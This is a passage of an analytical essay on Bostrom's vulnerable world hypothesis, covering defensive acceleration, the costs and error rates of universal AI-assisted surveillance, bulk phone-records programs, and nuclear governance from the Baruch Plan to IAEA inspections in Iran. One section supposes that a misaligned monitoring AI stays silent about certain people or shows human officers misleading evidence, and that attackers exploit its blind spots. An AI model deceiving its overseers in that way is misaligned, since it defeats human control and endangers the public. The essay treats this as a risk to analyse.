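Some critics use Bostrom's own urn metaphor to argue against him. They suppose that every black ball has at least one antidote, a technology that makes it harmless. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one ball at a time has a 50% chance of drawing the black one first, with no protection, while someone who draws both at once always has the antidote. On this model, more people should be inventing more things at the same time.

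One view is that societies should also be inventing faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that a weapon would arrive in year 10 and the defense against it in year 30, with a 5% chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 64%. If progress is twice as fast, the weapon arrives in year 5 and the defense in year 15, so the world is exposed for ten years instead of twenty and the risk falls to 40%. On this view, restrictions may backfire, because an imprecise rule delays defenses as well as dangerous technologies.

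But a defense also has to be deployed after it is discovered. If factories, hospitals and regulators need five years to do that, however fast the research goes, the figures become 72% and 54%. Even if the weapon and the defense are discovered on the same day, there is a 23% risk over the five years before the defense is in use. Faster progress still helps in this example, though less than in the simple model. It also brings the weapon forward by five years, time that might have been used to prepare for it.

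The other common reply is that an attacker may need to succeed only once, while a defense has to hold everywhere. If 200 cities each have a 99% chance of stopping an attack, the chance that all of them do is only 13%. This argument is strong when one success would devastate civilization, but weaker for contagious diseases, because a defense against them can work without stopping every infection. If each patient would infect three others, an outbreak dies out once precautions prevent a little over two thirds of those infections. Far more people also want to prevent a catastrophe than want to cause one.

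Defenders of the antidote model can answer that a real antidote is by definition cheap and powerful enough to work when it arrives at the same time as the danger. If infecting someone costs an attacker five dollars, for instance, a vaccine might have to cost one dollar a dose. This definition answers the objection but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. The critics argue that beneficial inventions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so each danger probably has a matching antidote. That doesn't follow, since a million useful inventions might include no defense against a particular weapon. People have had nuclear weapons since 1945 and still can't reliably stop a large nuclear attack.

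### Looking into the urn

Ćirković hopes to find black balls in advance by using a map that would resemble the "tech tree" in strategy games, which shows players what they must invent before they can invent something else. If researchers could see what lies ahead, it would be strange to keep advancing in random directions. He lists existing tools that might help, such as patent analysis, surveys of experts, and mathematical methods for ranking technologies when the evidence is vague and the criteria conflict.

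The obvious objection is that the space of possible technologies is far too large to map. Some dangers may also come from how a whole society uses a technology. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible, as Orville Wright was when he said that no airplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that this doesn't prove the map is feasible, but he puts the burden of proof on the skeptics. I would put it at least partly on whoever wants to rely on the map.

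 Someone who plans to steer by it needs evidence that it shows the worst hazards.

Nielsen compares the mapmaker to a good car mechanic, who can find a fault without knowing every part. But a mechanic works on a car that other people have already designed, and much of the map would cover things that nobody has designed. One of his own notes offers a better precedent. H. G. Wells described nuclear warfare in a novel of 1914, almost twenty years before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, so at least one dangerous technology was foreseen well in advance. However, the novel also helped to inspire Szilard. Nielsen sees a similar pattern in artificial intelligence, where early warnings seem to have encouraged several ambitious people to found what became the leading companies. A map of dangerous technologies may likewise lead some of its readers to pursue them.

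### Building defenses first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has built a program around differential development. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that pursuing profit will not automatically lead in the right direction. He calls his approach d/acc, short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025) he says people should build technologies that favor defense over attack without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other, because free societies do best when defense is easy, and people end up ruled by whoever is strongest when it is hard.

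Buterin quotes Bostrom's description of the High-tech Panopticon and objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He writes that research funded by major governments may have started the Covid pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed, but his argument depends only on the possibility that the authorities themselves make a catastrophic mistake, which surveillance of citizens would not prevent.

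He illustrates the alternative with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Sewage monitoring has helped stop two earlier outbreaks, and filters already clean most indoor air. People carry air testers that can detect the new virus within a day or so of its sequencing, and ordinary medical facilities can make a vaccine within weeks. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the disease disappears in two months. The scenario involves a lot of monitoring, but most of it is for viruses, and cryptography protects the personal data that people share.

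By January 2025, *d/acc* could cite progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and government identity systems using zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. These are useful first steps, but they fall far short of the world of 2042.

Defenses can also weaken over time. Halvorsen reported in *Buterin* (2026), a short news story, that the Ethereum Foundation declared BN254, a widely used piece of cryptography, insecure in December 2026. Many zero-knowledge proofs, one of d/acc's main tools, rely on BN254. The foundation told users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where payments come from, to withdraw their money. Buterin said that the cryptography behind Ethereum's validators, the computers that confirm transactions, was no longer comfortably safe. Ethereum's developers plan to switch to a different kind of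 cryptography, which is possible because they had warning.

Defenses are also hard to fund. Clean air and secure software protect even people who haven't paid for them, so markets supply too little of both. Nielsen observes that neither Bostrom nor Buterin has worked out how to make protective technology profitable, and suggests taxing companies for the harm their products do to others, as a carbon tax does. Buterin has experimented with ways to fund such work. In his latest, jurors compare pairs of projects, and competing AI models extend their judgments to thousands of others. This method divides money among projects but doesn't raise it.

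The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI, who said defenses might take decades to build while the danger was only years away. He now accepts that slowing dangerous development may also be necessary. He prefers making people legally liable for harm, and if that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's computing power temporarily. *d/acc* describes both as stopgaps. A worldwide cut would require governments to cooperate, so his program doesn't entirely avoid the need for global governance.

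For Type-1 dangers from biology or hacking, d/acc is a serious alternative to watching everybody. It would help less against nuclear explosions, and some defenses could make a Type-2a vulnerability worse. A country with a reliable missile shield might no longer fear retaliation, which would make it safer to strike first.

### What the case for surveillance assumes

A technology is a black ball only if ordinary measures fail against it, so surveillance is necessary only if defense fails. Anyone who wants to monitor a whole population because of a particular technology has to show that no defense could be in place in time, that the materials are too common to control, and that attacks that got past every other measure would together still be devastating.

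Nobody can show whether measures short of mass surveillance would be enough against a technology that nobody has imagined. The argument for mass surveillance therefore rests on a guess that at least one future invention will defeat every other defense people could have prepared. Clean indoor air would offer some protection even against an unidentified airborne disease, but there is no known equivalent for a bomb made of metal and glass.

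## What monitoring everyone would take, and whether it would work

If people could make a city-destroying bomb from metal and glass, the only defense left in Bostrom's argument would be to stop every bomber before the bomb goes off. Police everywhere would have to watch even people they had no reason to suspect. Whether that could work depends mostly on the system's error rates. A system that stops enough attackers to save civilization from weapons that each destroy one city could be almost useless against a weapon that one person could use to destroy civilization.

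### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes such a system in a short vignette. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a descendant of the ankle tag and the police body camera. He says he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of uses people could find for the device. The system works in five steps.

1. The tag films in several directions, records sound, and continuously uploads the encrypted recording.
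2. AI interprets the recording in real time and classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
3. If the activity looks suspicious, the AI relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that is open day and night. There a "freedom officer" watches it on several screens and listens through headphones.
4. The officer chooses a response. It might be a question to the wearer through the tag, a request for a better view, or a visit from an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
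5. If the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest, or the wearer may face some other penalty.

People may take the tag off only where other sensors can replace it, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers to prevent abuse, though it is unclear whether that would restrain a government bent on abuse. Encryption would give a plotter little protection, because the tag records whatever its wearer types or reads on a screen.

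Bostrom says the details are only illustrative, and in a note he suggests a variant with fewer officers. The AI would send an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would receive the full version if at least ten voted to investigate. Such a panel could be accurate even if most of its members would miss a real plot. Suppose, using invented figures, that each citizen has a 5% chance of voting to investigate an innocent person and a 20% chance of voting to investigate a real plot. The panel would refer about 3% of the innocent clips and 99.8% of the real plots.

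This works only if the citizens make their mistakes independently. Hardly any of them could tell from a video whether someone with a pipette was growing a dangerous virus or a harmless one, so nearly all 100 would be guessing. Also, if the AI picked out one clip per person per year, everybody on Earth would have to watch an average of 100 clips a year.

### Catching someone in time

According to Bostrom, whether an attack can be intercepted depends on how long it takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they differ from behavior that nobody wants to prohibit. He thinks a state that made full use of today's technology could plausibly stabilize a considerable part of the range of Type-1 vulnerabilities. He doesn't say how large a part, and his scenarios vary greatly in these three respects.

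Preparation time can matter more than the quality of the monitoring. If the system has a 1% chance of detecting a plotter on each day of preparation, someone who needs a year has a 2.6% chance of escaping detection (0.99^365). If five people each work for a year, as in "moderately easy nukes", the chance that all five escape detection is about one in 90 million. But in "very easy nukes", where anyone can build the bomb in an afternoon, 99% of plotters would finish undetected. Police also need time to arrive, so even an instant alarm may come too late to stop someone who can build a weapon quickly.

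These figures assume that each day brings an independent chance of detection, which is often false. If the AI mistakes growing a virus for brewing beer on the first day, it will probably do so on the last day as well, so a year of footage is little more useful than a day of it.

"Easy nukes" has the opposite problem, because the preparations are visible but look like ordinary activity. Anyone carrying a mobile phone or wearing a freedom tag already has the glass, metal and battery. The AI would have to recognize the particular arrangement that makes a bomb, and somebody would first have to tell it what to look for.

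If nobody foresaw a black ball, the first person to discover it would be doing something that isn't on the monitoring system's list of forbidden activities. A very capable AI might infer the danger for itself, or the system might treat every unexplained experiment as suspicious, which would produce many more alarms. Otherwise, universal recording mainly helps against the second attacker and those who follow. That protection is worth much less if the first attack kills billions than if each attack destroys a city.

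Surveillance also does less for the other types of vulnerability. Bostrom describes one Type-2b case where it could be important, a growing "runaway mob" that kills everyone who refuses to join. He also imagines an invention that lets criminal enterprises expand far beyond what the police can now control. He doubts that surveillance would help against Type-2a, noting that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments with enough control over their own people to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Better domestic surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but it might equally make such wars worse.

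### Cost and staff

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, monitoring the entire world would cost less than 1% of world output. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projected a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so monitoring everyone would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects 2026 world output of $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. The cost would be about 0.9% of world output at market exchange rates and 0.5% at purchasing power parity.

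When Bostrom's article appeared in 2019, the claim that the cost would be below 1% of world output was true only at purchasing power parity. At $140 for each of about 7.75 billion people, the cost would have been 0.8% of output at purchasing power parity but 1.2% at market rates. The market-rate share fell just below 1% in 2025, based on the IMF's output figure and the United Nations estimate of 8.25 billion people in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). Some of this fall is due to inflation, because $140 buys less than it did in 2019.

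The market-rate figure seems fairer because much of the money would go on cameras, chips and data centers, which cost roughly the same everywhere. Purchasing power parity values a haircut in India at close to its American price, which raises India's measured output but doesn't help it buy imported chips. The system would also take a larger share of output in poorer countries. In a country that produces $1,000 per person per year, it would take 14%, so richer countries would probably have to pay for it.

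All of this assumes the $140 figure, which Bostrom doesn't present as an estimate of what the system would cost. It comes to 1.6 cents for each hour of monitoring, which has to pay for the tag, data transmission, storage, computing and the officers. A modest video stream of one megabit per second would produce about 4 terabytes per person per year, although the system could delete most of it once the AI had checked it. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall, by nearly eliminating many crimes and reducing the cost of police, courts and prisons. That could be right, but only if the system works as he describes.

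Without AI, monitoring everyone would be unaffordable. Watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 officers working 40 hours a week, so watching everybody would take about 34 billion officers. AI reduces this number by filtering out material that humans don't need to see, and the remaining labor cost depends on how often it raises an alert. The table assumes that an officer spends ten minutes on each alert, works 1,800 hours a year and costs $20,000 a year.

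| Alerts per person | Waking minutes per alert | Officers needed worldwide | Share of the $140 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 960 | 277 million | 480% |
| One a month | 29,000 | 9 million | 16% |
| One a year | 350,000 | 760,000 | 1% |

If the AI raised one false alarm per person per day, it would judge 959 of every 960 waking minutes correctly, but the system would still be unaffordable. At one false alarm per person per year, the officers would be a minor expense. The feasibility of the Panopticon therefore depends at least as much on the AI's accuracy as on the falling price of cameras.

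A large staff is also a security problem. To judge whether an alert is serious, officers need some idea of what the forbidden weapon looks like. If each of 760,000 officers had a one in 100,000 chance of leaking that information, it would almost certainly get out. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the officers does. The designers could keep the officers ignorant and have them obey every warning from the AI, but then the officers could no longer correct its mistakes.

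### False alarms and misses

Suppose 8,000 people, one in a million of the world's population, are plotting an attack. A system that catches 99.9% of them within the year, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, would be extraordinarily accurate. It would catch 7,992 plotters and miss 8. It would also flag about 8 million innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a plotter.

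In general, if *π* is the share of plotters in the population, *c* the share of plotters the system catches and *f* the share of innocent people it flags, the probability that a flagged person is a plotter is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When plotters are very rare, this is close to *πc*/*f*. Raising *c* from 99.9% to 100% barely changes it. Only a lower *f* helps much, and even an *f* of 0.1% a year is demanding, because if the AI judged each waking minute separately, it could raise only one false flag in about 350 million minutes.

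Bostrom guesses that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, this means 800,000 innocent prisoners. If the police detained everyone flagged by the system above, they would lock up ten times as many innocent people. He also mentions a policy of detaining anyone who, based on unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. A flag from this system would raise that chance to only 0.1%, too low to justify detention even under that policy. To reach his ratio of a hundred to one, the system would have to flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000 per year.

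In the Panopticon, a flag leads first to a conversation rather than to prison, and 8 million awkward conversations a year would be worth it to save 7,992 cities. If officers then clear 99.9% of the innocent people, about 8,000 remain under suspicion, roughly one for each plotter. But if they also wrongly clear 1% of the plotters, they release another 80. Each extra stage of review protects the innocent and also gives the guilty another chance to be released. Bostrom suggests a milder version, in which the authorities would only bar people under weak suspicion from buying the necessary equipment. This would make a false alarm much less harmful, but it helps only when the equipment is specialized.

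How much the misses matter depends on the weapon. If each missed plotter destroys one city, losing 8 cities would be appalling, but surveillance would have saved civilization. If each plotter can release a pathogen that ends civilization, 8 misses would end it just as surely as 8,000.

The formula for willing attackers also gives the required miss rate. If the system misses each of *K* plotters independently with probability *m*, the chance that at least one gets through is about 1 − *e*^(−*Km*). To keep this below 1% with 8,000 plotters, *m* can be at most about one in 800,000. The 99.9% system has a miss rate 800 times as high, so it would almost certainly fail. The next table shows how the requirement changes if plotters are rarer. It assumes that any missed plotter succeeds and that the system still flags 0.1% of innocent people.

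| Plotters in the world | Highest tolerable miss rate | Innocent people flagged per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 1 in 80,000 | 10,000 |
| 80 | 1 in 8,000 | 100,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 800 | 1 million |

People who think the apocalyptic residual is tiny should find near-perfect prevention more achievable, but they should also expect nearly all of the system's work to involve innocent people. Those who think it is large can point to a better ratio of guilty to innocent, but their system would need reliability that is hard even to imagine.

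If many attacks would fail anyway, the requirement is looser. When only one missed plotter in ten succeeds, a miss rate of one in 80,000 is enough to keep the annual chance of a successful attack at 1% with 8,000 plotters. Some people might also give up because they expect the police to stop them. Even someone willing to die may see no point in an attempt bound to fail. But the calculation covers a single year. If 8,000 new plotters appeared every year, the 1% annual chance would add up to 63% over a century.

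The same error rates would produce far fewer errors in a smaller population. Bostrom notes that only specialists may be able to use a dangerous technique at first, perhaps for several years. Sotos counted roughly 180,000 experienced genetic researchers. If we again assume that one person in a million is a plotter, a system that flags 0.1% of the innocent would flag 180 of these researchers a year, few enough for investigators to examine each case carefully. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance of missing a plotter would be about one in 5,500, mainly because there would probably be no plotter to miss. This advantage disappears once the technique becomes easy enough for anyone to use.

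Another of Bostrom's variants gives tags only to people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern". This would be far cheaper, but it would miss anyone not on the list. If the list included 90% of the 8,000 plotters, the other 800 would go unwatched, however good the tags were.

### What bulk phone records revealed

No government has run a High-tech Panopticon, but the United States has collected information about most of its population to find unknown terrorists. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran this program, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent, bipartisan federal agency, evaluated it in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The evaluation is unusually well informed because the board's members received classified briefings and a demonstration of the program.

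*Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the board chairman's testimony to Congress, describes how the agency collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. To search them, an analyst began with a "seed", a number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and one step further. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, with no overlap, a single seed would lead to about a million numbers.

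According to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*, the oversight board found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis and with two of its twelve recommendations, but EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes the board as unanimous in finding that the program had "not proven useful in identifying unknown terrorists or terrorist plots". By then the NSA had been collecting phone records in bulk for about twelve years.

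A narrower successor did little better. According to Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*, fifteen intelligence reports cited its call records from 2015 to 2019, and only two gave the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) information it did not already have. The bureau vetted a person after one report and took no further action, and it opened a foreign intelligence investigation after the other. According to a separate statement in the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's report, the successor cost over $100 million, or at least $50 million for each of the two useful reports.

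The NSA also had trouble following the rules in both programs. Medine told Congress that the board had seen no bad faith in the original program, and attributed the violations to its technological complexity and vast scope. In the successor, data errors kept recurring despite the NSA's considerable efforts to fix them, and the agency suspended the program in early 2019. A worldwide system that interprets live video would be far more complex than a database of phone calls.

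The board was much more favorable about another program, run under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Under this program, the government collects the content of calls and emails, but only after selecting targets it reasonably believes to be foreigners outside the United States. E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA* reports that the board considered the program a strong and effective tool against terrorism. The two programs differed in what they collected as well as whom they covered, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of targeting. Still, the comparison fits the arithmetic, since choosing targets first raises the share of guilty people among those under surveillance.

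Defenders of the Panopticon can fairly reply that phone records do not show what anyone is building. A tag that films people's hands would supply much better evidence and let the police step in immediately. Real terrorist plots are also rare, so there may have been few for the phone program to find. But the program's searches started from known suspects and followed their contacts, so they would never have found someone who worked alone and called no suspects. Bostrom's Type-1 attacker could easily be such a person. To find one, a system has to recognize dangerous behavior in somebody with no suspicious connections, and the phone records provide no evidence that anyone can do that.

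### The AI as a point of failure

In the Panopticon, officers see only what the AI sends them. If it fails to flag a plotter, no human is likely to notice. Supervisors could check random samples of the unflagged footage, but with one plotter per million people, they would have to review a million people, on average, to find one. They would do better to stage fake plots and count how many the AI misses. But by a standard statistical rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below one in 800,000 would take about 2.4 million staged plots without a single miss. The staged plots would also have to resemble real ones, including those that use weapons nobody has thought of.

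The calculations so far have treated misses as independent, but one AI watching everybody is likely to have the same blind spots everywhere. Compare two systems that both miss 0.1% of plotters on average. The first misses each plotter independently. The second has a 99.9% chance of catching all 8,000 plotters and a 0.1% chance of catching none. If each plotter can destroy a city, the first system is better, because it would lose about 8 cities, while the second carries a small risk of losing 8,000. If one plotter can end civilization, the second is far better, because it has a 0.1% chance of failing, while the first is almost certain to fail.

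This is not reassuring in the pathogen case, because plotters will look for the AI's blind spots instead of hitting them by chance. Someone who discovers that the AI ignores a certain way of working can use that method deliberately or publish it for others. A figure of 0.1%, measured on people who weren't trying to deceive the system, could therefore be far too optimistic.

Designers could run two AI systems side by side and send an alert when either one flags someone. If each misses one plotter in a thousand and their errors are independent, together they miss only one in a million, which is just within the limit for 8,000 plotters. But if 1% of the first system's misses come from a blind spot that the second shares, the combined miss rate rises to about one in 90,000, roughly nine times the limit. Two systems trained on similar data could easily share more than 1% of their misses. The second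 system would also add up to another 8 million false alarms a year.

Intruders could also sabotage the system by hiding particular people from it, or by flooding the monitoring stations with false alerts while an accomplice carried out an attack. They could also watch through the tags, which would record passwords as people typed them, scientists handling dangerous pathogens, and perhaps soldiers guarding nuclear weapons. These recordings would be an excellent source for anyone who wanted to learn how to make a forbidden weapon. The designers could exempt the most sensitive workplaces from monitoring, but the people there are among those most able to cause a catastrophe.

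The AI might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its designers did not intend. Some of Bostrom's critics regard this as a decisive flaw. They find it strange to reduce existential risk by letting an AI watch nearly everything people do and send armed police to anyone it considers dangerous. Bostrom's design puts a human officer between the AI and the police. That would restrain a system that raised too many alarms, but not one that raised none about certain people or showed officers misleading evidence about others.

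How serious this is depends on what the AI has to recognize. A simple classifier that recognizes known equipment would be enough to detect a familiar weapon with distinctive parts. Such a classifier has no plans of its own, and engineers can test it thoroughly. To detect an unfamiliar weapon, the AI would have to understand science well enough to see that an experiment was dangerous before anyone had said so. An AI with that ability could probably also work out how to make the weapon.

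## What a world authority would have to do

Even a government that could watch everything its citizens did would have no power over other governments. Bostrom argues for global governance because some dangers come from states themselves, and others come from individuals in states that fail to stop them.

### Why policing at home is not enough

In the "safe first strike" scenario, whichever nuclear power attacks first comes through fairly well and the other is destroyed. Suppose that attacking first would cost a government *c* and being attacked would cost it *L*. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability *r*, waiting costs *rL* on average, so attacking looks better whenever

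*r* > *c*/*L*.

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 10 (invented figures), a suspicion of just over 10% is enough to justify striking first. Each government also knows that the other can make the same calculation, which is a reason to raise its estimate of *r*. After the mid-1960s, the prospect of retaliation made *c* almost as large as *L*, so striking first would have made sense only if a government was nearly certain of an attack.

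Domestic surveillance does not lower *r* and might raise it. A state with no leakers, protesters or draft dodgers can prepare for war quickly and in secret, and its rival has to allow for that.

Bostrom calls the solution trivial once effective global governance exists. The authority could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, then inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Or it could keep its own arsenal as a buffer against any state that tried, which would raise *c* for the attacker. But nearly all the difficulty lies in making the governance effective.

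One state's failure to control the pathogen that kills billions defeats every other state's efforts. The United Nations has 193 members. If each independently had a 99% chance of maintaining adequate controls, the chance that all of them did would be only 14%. For that chance to reach 99%, each state's chance of failing could be no more than about one in 19,000.

Even a small country without controls matters. If it has five million people and one person in a million is willing to attack, there is a 99% chance that it contains at least one such person. Plotters from elsewhere would also have a good reason to move there. Bostrom compares such a country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

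But if each attacker could destroy only one city, the same country would produce about five attacks, and civilization would survive. The world can also usually tolerate a few states that do nothing about a Type-2b danger. Each state would like to be one of those few, so Bostrom wants an authority that can make all of them do their part.

### The powers Bostrom asks for

According to Bostrom, the authority would have to be able to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development and use of potential black balls, and manage the worst tragedies of the commons. It would not have to make states cooperate on anything else, so trade, taxes and migration could presumably stay with national governments.

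These few powers are still enormous. To regulate a black ball, inspectors might have to enter any laboratory in the world, including military ones. To prevent a great-power war, the authority would have to stop the strongest state from doing something its leaders thought necessary for survival. An institution that could do that could probably also control trade and taxes, regardless of the limits in its charter.

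Bostrom says a single dominant superpower would be enough in theory. It would avoid the holdout problem because nobody else would have to agree. But nobody could restrain the superpower itself or close its laboratories if they were the reckless ones. Becoming dominant could also be dangerous, since a rival may be unable to tell a bid for dominance from preparations for a first strike. Hegemony might therefore be a reasonable substitute if it already existed when the vulnerability appeared, but a race to achieve it could create the Type-2a danger it was supposed to remove.

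### The plan of 1946

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed much of American wartime science, expected the lead to last no more than three or four years and thought that only international agreements could provide security after that. Their view shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote. It is named after Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who chaired its consultants.

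The consultants concluded that ordinary inspection would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. Los Alamos National Laboratory also describes a worry that people without enough knowledge would fail to recognize new threats as they arose.

The Baruch Plan proposed international ownership of nuclear materials. As *you need to know about the baruch plan* recounts, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's entire supply of uranium and thorium, from the mine onward. Once the controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

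Ownership makes violations much easier to recognize. If only the authority may mine uranium, anyone else who mines it is breaking the rules, whatever explanation they give, so inspectors only have to establish that the mine exists. This avoids most of the false alarms that would overwhelm the High-tech Panopticon, but it works because uranium is scarce and processing it requires large plants.

The report relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. President Truman then chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed this. In his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he argued that fear of atomic weapons would not be enough to stop their use. He wanted definite penalties for violations that no state could veto.

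The point about the veto is easy to defend, because each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block action against itself. If penalties had needed the Council's approval, the Soviet Union, the country most likely to build the next bomb, could have vetoed any penalty against it.

### Why it failed

The American and Soviet governments disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from the Australian foreign minister, quoted Baruch's sequence, in which controls and punishments would take effect before the manufacture of bombs stopped and the authority disposed of existing ones. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed this order. According to a telegram from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, he proposed an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks.

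Each side proposed a sequence that would have left the other vulnerable first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet one, the United States would have had to give up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

They also disagreed about voting. The authority would decide by majority and would not answer to the Security Council. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) reports the Soviet objection that the United States clearly had the majority. A *New York Herald Tribune* story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reports that on December 30 the commission adopted the main principles, including the ban on vetoes, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland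 abstaining. Baruch had won, but Gromyko could see that future votes on Soviet violations would probably go against his country. The talks dragged on until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Historians still dispute whether either government was sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from the events of 1944 to 1951 that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* calls the proposal an "early, serious attempt". Skeptics can point out that the United States kept making bombs and tested two in the Pacific within six weeks of Baruch's speech.

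The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* presents documents showing that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Their own bomb project was already well under way. If they were determined to finish it, Baruch's penalties made no difference, because a gentler plan would have failed too. That seems more likely, though nobody can know how they would have responded to a plan that kept the veto.

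### Inspection by consent

The world got a much weaker system instead. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, doesn't own mines or enrichment plants. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make any and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board of 35 countries can report it to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. So the IAEA lacks the ownership the consultants wanted and the penalties Baruch wanted.

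Inspection of this kind can produce very precise knowledge while it lasts. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the agency put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms. Uranium at that level is a short technical step from weapons grade, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs.

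In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026) notes, and the United States joined in. The timing doesn't prove the finding caused the attack. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran cited safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

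Cooperation had partly recovered by November 2025, when Grossi told the board that inspectors were back in Iran and had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). But a new war began in February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending it, and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would resume. They did not resume at the bombed sites.

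In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) explains why the referral was unlikely to achieve much. The board followed the same procedure in 2006. The great powers agreed then, and the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. This time Russia and China, which both have vetoes, opposed the referral itself.

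By November 2026 inspectors had been shut out of the bombed sites for about 17 months. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA should normally check highly enriched material every month. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Newsday, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day the bombing started.

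The four Western governments that proposed the referral insist that a state cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, answers that an agency unwilling to condemn attacks on facilities cannot demand to inspect them (Rahman, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, 2026). Iran has also complained that others might misuse information about its program.

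Whether or not Iran's legal position is correct, a state that expects an attack has a strong reason to hide its most sensitive material from inspectors, because information about where it is kept would also help an attacker. A world authority would therefore have to protect the states it inspected as well as restrain them, and the IAEA has no means of protecting them.

The seriousness of this failure depends on the weapon. Ten nuclear bombs could kill millions of people but would probably not approach Bostrom's threshold. The world can survive inspectors losing sight of one country for a year and a half, provided no single country can end civilization. If the missing material were a pathogen that could kill billions, the inspection system would be nearly useless.

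### Would states submit?

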